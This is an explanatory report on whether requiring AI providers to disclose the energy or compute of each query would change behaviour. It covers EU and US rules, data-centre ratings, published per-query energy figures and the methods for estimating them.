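# Would mandatory disclosure of the energy or compute of each AI query change behaviour?

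## What per-query disclosure is and how it could change behaviour

Per-query disclosure is a proposed rule that would require companies offering AI models to state how much energy or computing each answer used. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres, and their users cannot see how much electricity this takes. As of September 2026, no AI company had published how its models compare on energy, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, told the Los Angeles Times for *How much more water and power does AI computing demand?* (2024) that websites should show the energy and water a request will need where people type it, much as Google shows the emissions of each trip to people searching for flights. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert,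 Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven jurisdictions and found none that requires companies to publish the energy their models use in answering.

Supporters expect such figures to influence both customers and companies. The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* summarises an argument by Michael Vandenbergh, Ethan Thorpe and Jonathan Gilligan of Vanderbilt University that disclosure would let conscientious customers choose models that suit their preferences and would give efficient companies an advantage over rivals. Ebert and colleagues add that some people might stop using generative AI for tasks that ordinary software or search does about as well.

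One reason to doubt that disclosure would change behaviour is that a smaller AI model usually performs worse, by an amount most users cannot judge, whereas an LED gives the same light as an old bulb for a fraction of the power. Klesel and Messer (2026) point this out in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, and also note that energy labels on other goods have sometimes had surprisingly modest effects. However, in tests included in *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator Arcep, some energy-efficient models gave answers as relevant as those of large ones.

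### The terms

A *query*, which many writers call a prompt, is one request to an AI model together with the answer it returns. Per-query disclosure concerns *inference*, which means running a trained model to produce an answer, rather than *training*, the earlier process that builds the model from data.

Models read and write text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, so "unbreakable" might become "un", "break" and "able". A model writes its answer one token at a time, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. Companies that sell access to their models usually charge by the token.

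A *watt-hour* (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) lists published figures of 0.24 to 0.34 Wh for a typical query, enough to run a ten-watt LED bulb for about one and a half to two minutes.

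*Compute* is the amount of computing work, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or in time on a given chip. More compute generally means more energy, but the same arithmetic takes less electricity on a more efficient chip or in a building with better cooling. A rule could require providers to disclose either. Compute is probably easier for a provider to attribute to a single answer, but most readers of the figure would care about energy.

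### Four forms of the rule

The most direct form of disclosure is a number beside each answer. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors read two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The site then reveals which models wrote the answers and shows an estimate of their environmental impact. Visitors see the estimate too late for it to affect their vote, though it could affect what they do next time. A figure shown before the user presses "send" could affect the decision to send that query, but it can only be a forecast because the answer's length isn't yet known. In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that makes such a forecast by assuming that each answer will be as long as the question.

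Many queries come from other programs rather than people. For these, the rule could require a machine-readable field, a labelled entry in the data returned with the answer. OpenGateLLM, French government software that relays queries to AI models, already attaches a minimum and maximum estimate in kilowatt-hours to each answer, according to its *Environmental footprint* documentation. The French state's Albert API, a connection through which other programs can use AI models, returns the same kind of range alongside the token count and the cost. A business could add up these estimates for its accounts or write software that automatically picks the model that uses less energy.

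Both French services estimate their figures rather than metering electricity at the provider. OpenGateLLM calculates its figure from the number of tokens in the answer, the time the request took, and the size of the model, which the operator enters in a settings file. If the operator leaves the size out, the software returns a footprint of zero, which a careless reader could mistake for a real result. Outside estimates like these vary widely. The Regulatory Review reports that when Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan tried four calculators of AI energy use, the highest estimate for the same model was 58 times the lowest. They conclude that calculators are unlikely to make up for companies' lack of disclosure.

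A letter grade would describe each model as a whole, like the energy label on a refrigerator. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, introduced a version with one to five stars in *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*, alongside a public ranking of 166 models on ten tasks. It divides the range of energy that the models' chips use on a task into five equal bands and gives five stars to models in the lowest band. Each rating is tied to a dated ranking because it compares a model only with the others Hugging Face had tested by then.

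The remaining form of disclosure is a report to a regulator on one model or an entire data centre. The public may never see it. For instance, Ebert and colleagues note that the EU's existing transparency duties for AI models require reporting to authorities bound by confidentiality rules.

Only the number beside an answer and the machine-readable field count as per-query disclosure, because only they vary with the answer. A grade is model-level disclosure because it stays the same whether the user wants a one-line definition or a forty-page report. A regulator's file is model-level when it covers a model, and facility-level when it covers a data centre without separating AI from other work. Arcep suggests that a mandatory European label might show the energy consumed "per prompt", but a label fixed to a model can show only an average or the result of a standard test, which is still model-level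 disclosure. An average hides large differences between requests. In Garland and Heneghan's model of AI use at Australian universities, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity.

### Two routes to an effect

Disclosure can lower energy use through the people who read the figure or through the companies that have to publish it.

On the user route, suppose someone asks a chatbot to shorten an email and the reply comes with "0.3 Wh" in small type underneath. That line could save energy only if the person notices it, understands whether 0.3 Wh is a lot, and has an alternative, such as a smaller model, a shorter answer, an ordinary web search or no query at all. They then have to switch and stick with the change in the following weeks. The chatbot that Patkar and colleagues built has features that help with each step. It puts a note on every reply for people to notice,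 and comparisons with charging a phone help them understand it. A control with three modes, from energy-efficient to high-performance, gives them an alternative, and a dashboard of past use might help them keep up the habit. A law that required only the number would guarantee the note, but providers could decide whether to offer the other features.

The provider route needs no action from users. A company may change its product because the published figure would otherwise look bad, which is called *reformulation*. It could make a smaller model the default or shorten its standard answers. It could also adjust its *routing*, the software that sends each query to a smaller or larger model without the user choosing. These changes can affect every query at once, including those from people who never look at the figure.

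Disclosure puts pressure on a company only if rivals, journalists or large customers can compare its figures with those of others. Figures shown to individual users don't allow this until someone collects many of them, so a grade for each model may put more pressure on providers than a per-query figure would. Companies also have their own reasons to save electricity. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times in 2024 that it was "constantly working to improve efficiencies". A disclosure rule can be credited only with savings beyond those the company would have made anyway.

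### The user route as a product

The steps of the user route multiply:

**saving = share of energy that users control × share who notice × share of those who switch × energy saved per switch × share that persists**

Each term is a fraction, and the result is a fraction of all the energy that inference uses. There is no separate term for understanding, because people who cannot make sense of the figure are mostly counted among those who do not switch. Energy used by queries with no alternative does not count as energy that users control.

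*The share of energy that users control* leaves out queries that nobody chose to send. In 2024, people could not turn off the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, according to the Los Angeles Times. Two years later, Arcep found that AI features that are on by default can be difficult or impossible to disable in some applications. Agents, AI systems that make many model calls on their own to finish a task, reduce users' control further, although users still decide whether to start one. In Garland and Heneghan's scenario for 2030, the total number of model calls is about twice the number of messages that people send.

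*The share who notice* depends heavily on design. More people will see a figure next to the "send" button than one behind a menu, and a program written to read the energy field will read it every time.

*The share of those who switch* has to be a net figure, because some people may find the disclosed number smaller than they had feared and ask more questions, offsetting part of what others save.

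*The energy saved per switch* depends on what people switch from and to. Heatmap News reports estimates by the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, that larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI use nearly four times as much energy on average as the same companies' smaller ones. Switching from a larger model to a smaller one would therefore save almost three-quarters of the energy. Turning off "reasoning", in which a model works through long intermediate steps before it answers, might save more. Ebert and colleagues cite tests in which reasoning models used on average about 30 times the energy of models without reasoning. Trimming a few words from a question saves very little.

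*The share that persists* is the fraction of the initial saving that remains over the period of interest. If everyone switches for one month and then switches back, the share over a year is one-twelfth.

As an illustration with invented numbers, if users control half of the energy, 40% of them notice the figure, 20% of those switch, each switch saves 75%, and half of the saving persists, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.015, a saving of 1.5%. Garland and Heneghan estimate, with wide uncertainty, that AI inference for a representative Australian university takes 17,300 kWh a year at present levels of use. Saving 1.5% of that would be about 260 kWh a year, roughly what an average French household uses in three weeks by Arcep's figures.

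Because no factor can exceed 1, the saving cannot exceed the smallest factor. If only 5% of people notice the number, the saving cannot exceed 5%, even if all of them switch permanently. Several moderate factors also produce a small saving, since five factors of one half multiply to about 3%.

The multiplication is exact only when each share is a share of energy, rather than of people or queries, and applies to what the previous factor left over. Counting queries instead of energy makes a large difference when use is as uneven as in the university model. Suppose people choose the small model for light questions and keep the large one for the most demanding tenth of their requests. They would have switched models for 90% of requests, but those requests had accounted for only about 40% of the electricity.

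### Kinds of evidence

The studies that estimate these factors vary widely in strength. In a randomised trial, a provider might show the figure to a randomly chosen half of its accounts and compare the energy the two halves use over several months. With enough accounts, any sizeable difference is due to the figure. Such a trial can measure the combined effect of noticing, switching and persistence, but it misses the provider route, because a company that redesigns its product usually does so for both halves. A before-and-after comparison with a control group can measure both routes. Researchers compare how much changed in a place where a rule came into force and in a similar place without one. This method assumes that the two places would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can fully check. It also fails if companies change their products everywhere at once.

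In a laboratory choice study, people pick between options set by the researchers. Klesel and Messer, for example, had 365 participants choose between a large and a small language model. This method isolates the decision to switch, but almost everyone is likely to notice the information, and a single choice doesn't show how long the effect would last. Field studies without a control group are closer to daily life but harder to interpret. Patkar and colleagues recruited eleven people through their own networks and followed them for five days. They calculated the saving against an imagined week in which every query ran in the most energy-hungry mode, but nobody knows how often the participants would have used that mode if the chatbot had shown them no figures.

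## What laws and proposals require now

No jurisdiction that Ebert and colleagues compared required per-query disclosure in February 2026, and only the EU had binding rules on disclosing the energy use of AI models. Those rules mainly concern training. Other governments that address the subject mostly regulate data centres, regardless of what the computers are used for. An EU rating scheme and an American bill from later that year also concern data centres. Perhaps the closest existing law is a French one requiring internet providers to tell subscribers the emissions from the data they use, but it does not cover AI answers.

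### The AI Act's energy documentation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to keep technical documentation on their *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task and power products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include the computing used to train the model and the model's energy consumption, which may be "known or estimated", according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A provider can therefore comply with one energy figure for a whole model, however many queries the model answers. Only authorities receive the figure, and they must keep it confidential.

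It is unclear whether that number has to include inference. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering training and operations. Ebert and colleagues read it more narrowly, because the relevant paragraph of Annex XI concerns the "process for development" of a model, and answering queries is not part of development. If they are right, a provider could comply without measuring the energy of a query.

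The Act requires even less of developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They must document the compute used in training but not the energy.

The Act also requires the Commission to request technical standards for reducing the energy that high-risk systems use over their lifecycle, and for "energy-efficient development" of general-purpose models. SDIA's *Article 1*, a commentary on the Act, notes that the Commission sent its request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. Such standards might eventually give companies a common way to measure energy, but for general-purpose models the wording again covers only development.

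The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A provider now risks a fine for lacking the required energy documentation, but not for keeping its figures from the public, because the Act doesn't require publication.

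### The dispute over missing data

Most large AI companies have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a set of guidelines that industry, civil society and academics drew up to help providers comply with the Act. Signatories agree to document how much compute their models use to answer queries, which is more than the Act requires on Ebert and colleagues' reading. But the Code is voluntary. A company can opt out at any time and show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and it might well do so if it thinks the Code goes beyond the law. Authorities would also have to work out energy use from the compute figures.

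The Code may be less strict than the Act because it exempts companies from giving an energy figure in some cases where they lack the data. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act throughout the legislative process, objected to this exemption (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). Three months later he complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes its transparency duties unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

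The wording of Annex XI partly supports him. It already allows an estimate where a company has no measurement, so a lack of meter readings would not seem to justify omitting the figure. A company that rents its computers might reply that it cannot even estimate the figure without data from the owner. But if the Code allows the omission on those grounds, the company has little reason to ask for the data.

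The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend parts of it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the inquiry that followed. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission why it thought it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the Code "general validity" across the EU. Lagodinsky had suggested such an act so that the Code would apply uniformly. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* dates the inquiry's opening to 19 February 2026 and gives the case number as 3162/2025/MIK.

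Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026, and the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome. The Ombudsman can do little more than encourage the Commission, because she cannot give it orders. The decision did not itself remove the exemption. Even if the Commission did remove it, the files on AI models would be more complete but still confidential, so users would see nothing new.

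### A possible energy label for AI models

The Commission has also considered public disclosure. From April to 15 May 2026, it held a consultation for a study on measuring the energy use and emissions of AI. Digital Watch reports that the study covers inference as well as training, and that the Commission sought views from developers, businesses that deploy AI, and suppliers of components and services. It asked them whether they could get the data needed to assess energy use, and which measures of AI performance would be suitable. Performance matters because a model that uses half as much energy per attempt as another is less efficient if it needs three attempts to produce a usable answer and the other needs one.

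The study is meant to produce a common method of measurement for the AI Act's energy objectives and a design for a possible energy and emissions label. The label would disclose information at the model level. The method could be more useful for a per-query rule, because without a common method each company could choose what to count.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*, reported that the AI Act gives the Commission no power to require an energy-efficiency label, but that planned legislation on cloud computing and AI might. That legislation, the Cloud and AI Development Act, was already under debate by June. Euronews' *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026) links it to the Commission's aim of tripling the EU's data centre market within five to seven years.

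*Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, says that the Commission plans to use data centre ratings in sustainability assessments under the Act. However, a power to assess data centres would not allow it to require labels on AI models. The Commission also seems reluctant to add duties. On 26 November, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft that would leave new environmental commitments for data centres voluntary.

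### The A-to-G rating for data centres

The EU already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to an EU database, which publishes only combined totals. In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, claiming that EU rules keep the figures for individual sites secret (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*).

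A new rating scheme will use the same database to give each data centre a public label. The Commission published a draft in March 2026, but a dispute over nuclear power delayed the scheme, according to *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026). The July draft added separate indicators for nuclear energy. On 21 September the Commission issued the scheme as a delegated regulation, a detailed rule made under an existing law. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, would have two months to examine it. It takes effect only if neither objects. Under the July draft, the database would issue the first labels by 15 August 2027 and renew them every year.

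The energy grade depends on *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.5 means that for every kilowatt-hour the computers use, cooling and other overheads take another half. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), from the March draft, set these classes, which Linklaters found unchanged in July:

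| Class | PUE |
|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or less |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 |
| G | above 1.9 |

A second A-to-G scale grades water use. The March draft's label also showed the operator, the location, a size category and the share of renewable energy, but not the site's total electricity use.

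PUE measures how much energy a data centre uses beyond what its computers use, so it cannot show how much the computers use for one answer. A data centre that uses 1,150 kWh in total, of which its computers use 1,000 kWh, earns an A. Those 1,000 kWh would be enough for about 3.3 million queries at 0.3 Wh each, but only about 110,000 if each query went to a reasoning model that used 30 times as much, and the rating would be the same in both cases.

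The grade can get worse when the energy per query falls. Suppose the same operator installs a more efficient model that halves the computers' use to 500 kWh. The overhead falls only from 150 to 100 kWh, because part of it is fixed. The building now uses 600 kWh instead of 1,150 to answer the same queries, but its PUE rises from 1.15 to 1.2 and its grade drops to B.

Moving a query from a data centre with a PUE of 1.9 to one with a PUE of 1.15 would cut the energy used to answer it by about 39% if the computers were identical. The choice of model can make a much larger difference, but it is not shown on the label.

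In *Rating scheme for data centres in the EU* (2026), the European Commission says it wants the scheme to inform policy and help buyers choose more sustainable digital services. A company renting space in a data centre could use the label to choose one, but a chatbot user usually doesn't know which data centre will process a query and cannot choose another.

The EU may go further in later rules. Euronews' *EU moves to curb energy and water for data centres* (2026) reported that minimum performance rules would follow in 2027. The July draft would require the Commission to review the rating by the end of 2028 and consider adding indicators for the performance of the computing equipment. These would come closer to measuring the energy that AI work uses, but they would still describe a whole site.

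### The United States and other countries

In the US, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Don Beyer reintroduced the AI Environmental Impacts Act on 9 June 2026. According to a press release from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the bill would require AI data centres to report their energy use and environmental effects, and would fine those that don't. The Environmental Protection Agency would publish a study of AI's impacts over its whole lifecycle. The reports would cover whole facilities, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, would also bring experts together to set measurement standards. Congress could later build on those standards if it wanted figures for models or queries.

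Markey first introduced the bill in February 2024. Its named cosponsors are all Democrats, while Republicans hold both chambers of Congress, so it has little chance of passing soon. Ebert and colleagues describe earlier federal environmental bills as largely symbolic because of political polarisation.

They also report that the federal government has moved away from disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, stopped enforcing federal rules on climate disclosure, and a presidential order is intended to override state laws on AI. States have been active on data centres' energy use, but not on energy figures for individual models. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. It does not require them to disclose energy or compute, but a legislature could add both to the document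 they already have to publish.

China sets mandatory efficiency standards for data centres but has no disclosure rules specific to data centres or AI. Japan requires large energy users, including data centres, to report their consumption and their plans for improvement. Its target for data centres is a PUE of 1.4 by 2030, which would rate a D on the EU's scale, and it can fine those that do not comply. Ebert and colleagues describe the approaches of Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil as close to Japan's, and those of the United Kingdom and Canada as close to the American one. India had not settled on a policy.

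These differences allow companies to run their computers in countries with weak disclosure rules while serving users everywhere. A per-query rule could avoid this problem if it applied to any company that answers queries from people in a country, wherever its computers are. Regulators would still struggle to check figures from data centres abroad.

### A proposal for public figures

Ebert and colleagues want the EU to require public disclosure of the energy and water that models use in inference. They propose amending Article 53 of the AI Act and Annexes XI and XII. Annex XII lists what providers must tell businesses that build products on their models. Most of their proposal concerns model-level disclosure, and they do not ask for energy or water figures beside each answer.

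Ebert and colleagues consider two ways for companies to report total consumption. The first is a single annual figure for each AI system, such as the electricity that all of Claude used in a year. Buyers could compare these totals easily, but outsiders could not check them, and a large total might reflect popularity rather than inefficiency. The second is a set of detailed figures: the number of queries, the median energy per query, how widely queries vary around that median, and the share answered from stored results, which take far less energy than new ones. Ebert and colleagues recommend requiring both, so that researchers could use the detailed figures to test whether the total is plausible.

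For the public, they propose a grade such as Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, which would appear on a provider's home page and again before someone signs up or starts using a model. They would add this requirement to the Consumer Rights Directive, which already provides for a reparability score on products. Separate rules would cover cloud companies that sell mainly to businesses. Providers would have to submit their models for independent testing and the results would be public, so that providers could not each choose a method that made their own models look good. One of the four authors, Sasha Luccioni, works at Hugging Face, so the proposal would give legal force to her employer's method. Their evidence that a grade would change behaviour comes from studies of energy labels on household appliances.

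Companies might object that energy figures would expose trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues reply that a rival could not work out a company's chips or software from these figures, because consumption depends on too many hidden factors, including the size of the model, the number of queries it handles at once and the cooling. This argument is reasonable for averages but weaker for per-query figures. A rival could send thousands of carefully chosen queries and compare the energy each one used, which might reveal when a company routes queries to a smaller model. Rounding the figures would reduce this risk but also make small savings harder for users to see.

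The proposal would also give people the right to opt out of unnecessary generative AI and to choose models with a lower environmental impact. Unlike a disclosure rule alone, these rights would increase the share of energy that users control. Someone who saw that an AI summary above their search results had used 0.3 Wh could turn the summaries off.

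## How the energy of one AI query is calculated

An AI server works on answers for many people at once, so no meter shows the energy used by a single answer. A provider can measure the electricity its servers use, but then has to divide it among the answers. One method of dividing it can give a figure several times higher than another for the same answer.

### From server power to watt-hours

The calculation starts with the power a server draws while it works. Large models run mostly on servers with several graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum draw of a common eight-GPU server at 10.2 kilowatts and assumes that a busy one draws about 70% of that.

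The next number is how many tokens the server produces per second for all its users together. Dividing power by this number gives the energy per token, and multiplying by the length of the answer gives the energy the server spent on it. Two more factors bring in the rest of the data centre. PUE adds cooling and other overheads, and an allowance for idle machines adds the spare servers that wait for a surge in demand or a breakdown:

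**energy per answer = (server power ÷ tokens per second for all users) × tokens in the answer × PUE × idle allowance**

With power in watts, the result is in joules. A joule is one watt for one second, so 3,600 joules make a watt-hour.

Suppose a server draws 10 kW and produces 10,000 tokens a second. Each token takes 1 joule, so a 500-token answer takes 500 joules, or 0.14 Wh. A PUE of 1.1 adds 10% for data-centre overheads, which brings the total to 0.15 Wh. If the server produces only 2,000 tokens a second at the same power, each token takes 5 joules and the same answer takes 0.76 Wh, including overheads.

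Such differences in speed come largely from *batching*, or processing many users' answers together. For each new token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory. In a large batch, one reading is enough to produce the next token of many answers. A server with few requests does almost as much reading for far fewer tokens. But an underused server would draw somewhat less power than a busy one, so the real gap would probably be smaller than the fivefold one in the example. Larger batches can make each user wait longer, so a company that promises fast answers may use more energy per answer.

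The formula does not account for the length of the question. A model processes the whole question in one go before it starts to write, and writing the answer usually takes most of the energy. Oviedo and colleagues therefore scale energy with the length of the answer and assume a 500-token question. They warn that this underestimates the energy used for very long inputs, such as a 100,000-token contract.

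To account for idle machines, Oviedo and colleagues multiply the total by 1.31, which would raise the example from 0.15 to 0.20 Wh. Garland and Heneghan break this number down into factors of 1.08 for changes in demand during the day, 1.10 for the network between servers and 1.10 for spare machines. They call the factors for demand and spare machines illustrative because they don't come from measurements at any particular company.

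A provider could thus correctly report 0.14, 0.15 or 0.20 Wh for the same answer, depending on its *system boundary*, the list of what the figure includes. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies counting the emissions from their AI use, warns that published figures can differ by several orders of magnitude when some also include training and hardware manufacturing. A disclosure law would therefore have to specify what providers must include.

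### Actual energy, an average or a standard test

A law would also have to define "the energy of this answer". If the law defined it as the energy at the moment the server produced the answer, the same question might show 0.76 Wh at four in the morning and 0.15 Wh at noon. The person asking at four could lower the figure without changing the question or the model only by asking at a busier time.

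The provider could instead divide all the electricity a model used in the past month by the number of tokens it produced, then multiply the result by the number of tokens in each answer. This estimate would vary with the two things users can control, the model and the length of the answer. It would also be easier to audit, because electricity meters record totals.

A standard test runs every model on the same questions and hardware. This is the fairest way to compare models, but it doesn't measure the energy used for a user's actual answer. Average energy per query is probably the best basis for a figure shown beside each answer, and a standard test could supplement it for comparisons between companies. Both differ from marginal energy, the extra electricity that one more query uses, which can be much lower when the machines are running anyway.

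### What Google, OpenAI and Mistral published

In August 2025, Google published the most detailed figure from any large provider. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They first listed every model behind the app, including supporting models that only classify or route prompts. They then identified the machines that ran these models and measured the power drawn through their power supplies. They added the energy used by idle machines and data centre overheads, then divided the total over a day or longer by the number of prompts in the same period.

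The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh of the total and the processors and memory around them for 0.06 Wh. Idle machines and overheads such as cooling added about 0.02 Wh each. Google left out model training, users' own devices and the networks that carry prompts to its data centres. It also left out the network inside its data centres as negligible, though Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google gave no number to support this.

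Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, for comparison with earlier studies that tested chips under ideal conditions. Counting only the AI chips lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and including only the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt lowers it to 0.10 Wh. If a law specified which equipment to count but let companies choose which sites to measure, they could therefore report almost 30% less energy without saving any.

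The word "median" is slightly misleading for Google's figure of 0.24 Wh. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models rather than individual prompts, and reported the average for the model that answered the middle prompt. The figure therefore does not show how much energy use differs between short and long answers from the same model.

Google says the figure fell 33-fold in a year, mostly because of improvements to its models, including smaller ones designed to run efficiently. The figure depends on which model answers the median prompt, so moving most users to a smaller default model would lower it even if no model became more efficient. That move would save energy, but queries from users who stayed with a large model would use as much as before.

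Google hoped that publishing its method would make calculations across the industry more consistent. The figures from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, both also from the summer of 2025, show how much they differed:

| Company | Published figure | What was being described | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt in the Gemini app | AI chips, the computers around them, idle machines and overheads |
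| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not stated |
| Mistral | 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent and 45 ml of water | 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat | Emissions and water in a life-cycle assessment; no energy figure |

OpenAI's number comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which did not explain the method. If the number covers only the chips, ChatGPT uses far more energy per query than Gemini. If it is a true mean and covers everything, ChatGPT might use less, because a few very demanding queries can pull a mean well above the median.

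Mistral worked on its estimate with the French environmental agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. Unlike Google and OpenAI, it stated the length of the answer that the estimate covers. But it reported emissions, which nobody can convert into watt-hours without knowing how clean its electricity was and how much of the emissions came from sources other than electricity.

The emissions figures are not comparable either. Google reports 0.03 g per prompt, about one thirty-eighth of Mistral's figure, but it takes credit for the clean energy it buys, which lowers the emissions it counts per kilowatt-hour from 345 to 94 g. Without the credit, the electricity for a median prompt would cause about 0.08 g instead of 0.02 g. Ebert and colleagues add that neither company disclosed its product's total usage, so outsiders cannot calculate the overall impact.

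### Estimates from public data

Researchers without access to a provider's meters can fill in the formula with public data, but the results depend heavily on their assumptions. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT query used about 3 Wh, and in 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI assumed newer chips and a model that used fewer of its parameters for each token.

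In a 2026 study in *Joule*, Oviedo and colleagues, all at Microsoft, used ranges instead of single guesses. They combined published speeds for five open models, which anyone can download and run, with plausible ranges for server power, PUE and answer length, then calculated the energy for 10,000 random combinations. For models with more than 200 billion parameters and a median answer of 300 tokens, the median result was 0.31 Wh, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. These figures include PUE but not the 1.31 allowance.

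Energy use rises roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. When the median answer was 5,000 tokens, as is common for reasoning models, the median energy rose about 13-fold, to 3.91 Wh. Users often do not see most of those tokens.

The 0.31 Wh figure is close to Google's and OpenAI's, which the study treats as support for its method. The support is weak, because the middle half of the study's results spans nearly a factor of four and many other figures would also have fit. The study also assumes busy, well-run servers, which seems reasonable for a large provider but not for a university running its own model for a few hundred people.

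*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published energy estimates from 13 sources in an open database released in October 2026. It records whether each estimate counts the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, overheads such as cooling, and the manufacture of the hardware. Only 7 count all of the first four, which are the parts that use electricity during operation. Another five, including OpenAI's, come with no statement of what they count.

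To make the estimates comparable, Bahi converted them all to include the server and the data centre's overheads. For estimates that counted only the chips, this meant multiplying by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its chips-only figure. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer still ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, but the five that described the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large commercial service, fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The wider spread came mostly from outdated methods and differences in model size.

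This agreement is encouraging, but it depends partly on Bahi's decision to leave OpenAI's figure unchanged because it is unclear what the figure covers. If it covers only chips, the same conversion would raise it to 0.58 Wh, and the highest of the five figures would be 2.4 times the lowest instead of 1.8 times. Bahi's central value for a short answer, 0.34 Wh, is also the same as OpenAI's unexplained figure.

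There is less evidence for other kinds of query. Bahi gives 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh, but nine of the ten estimates behind this value come from a single study. Bahi says the database is not meant for ranking commercial products or for regulatory reporting.

### Why a typical figure gives the wrong total

A university could estimate the electricity its AI use consumes by multiplying a typical figure for the energy of one query by the number of questions its staff and students ask. Garland and Heneghan simulated this method in November 2026 and found that it would miss 70% of the electricity at present levels of use, and 93% in their scenario for 2030.

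The first reason is that the mean is much higher than the median. In their model, the median request uses 0.297 Wh, close to the companies' figures, but the mean is 0.797 Wh because some requests use far more energy than most. One in a hundred uses more than 8.6 Wh. A hundred requests would use about 80 Wh on average, while multiplying the median by a hundred gives only 30 Wh. The second reason is that one question from a user can trigger several calls to a model, especially when an agent handles it, and some of those calls process far more text than an ordinary question.

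The percentages depend on Garland and Heneghan's assumptions about what people use AI for, which they describe as illustrative. But the gap between median and mean also appears in Oviedo and colleagues' study. They calculate that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each. Dividing by the 1.31 allowance gives about 0.56 Wh, 1.8 times their median.

A law that lets companies publish a median would give customers a reasonable idea of how much energy a typical query uses, but no way to calculate their total. If companies instead gave a figure for each answer that reflected its actual length, customers could add the figures up.

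### Estimating models that outsiders cannot test

Researchers can install an open model on their own servers and measure the electricity it uses. They cannot do this with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because those models run only on machines the providers control. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating how much energy closed models use.

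The group first ran more than 20 open models in over 2,400 tests, with different chips, batch sizes and server set-ups. It then matched each closed model to the open models whose observed performance was most similar. It used those open models to project the closed model's energy per token, with a range to show the uncertainty. It found that the choice of model could change the energy used for the same task by a factor of more than 30.

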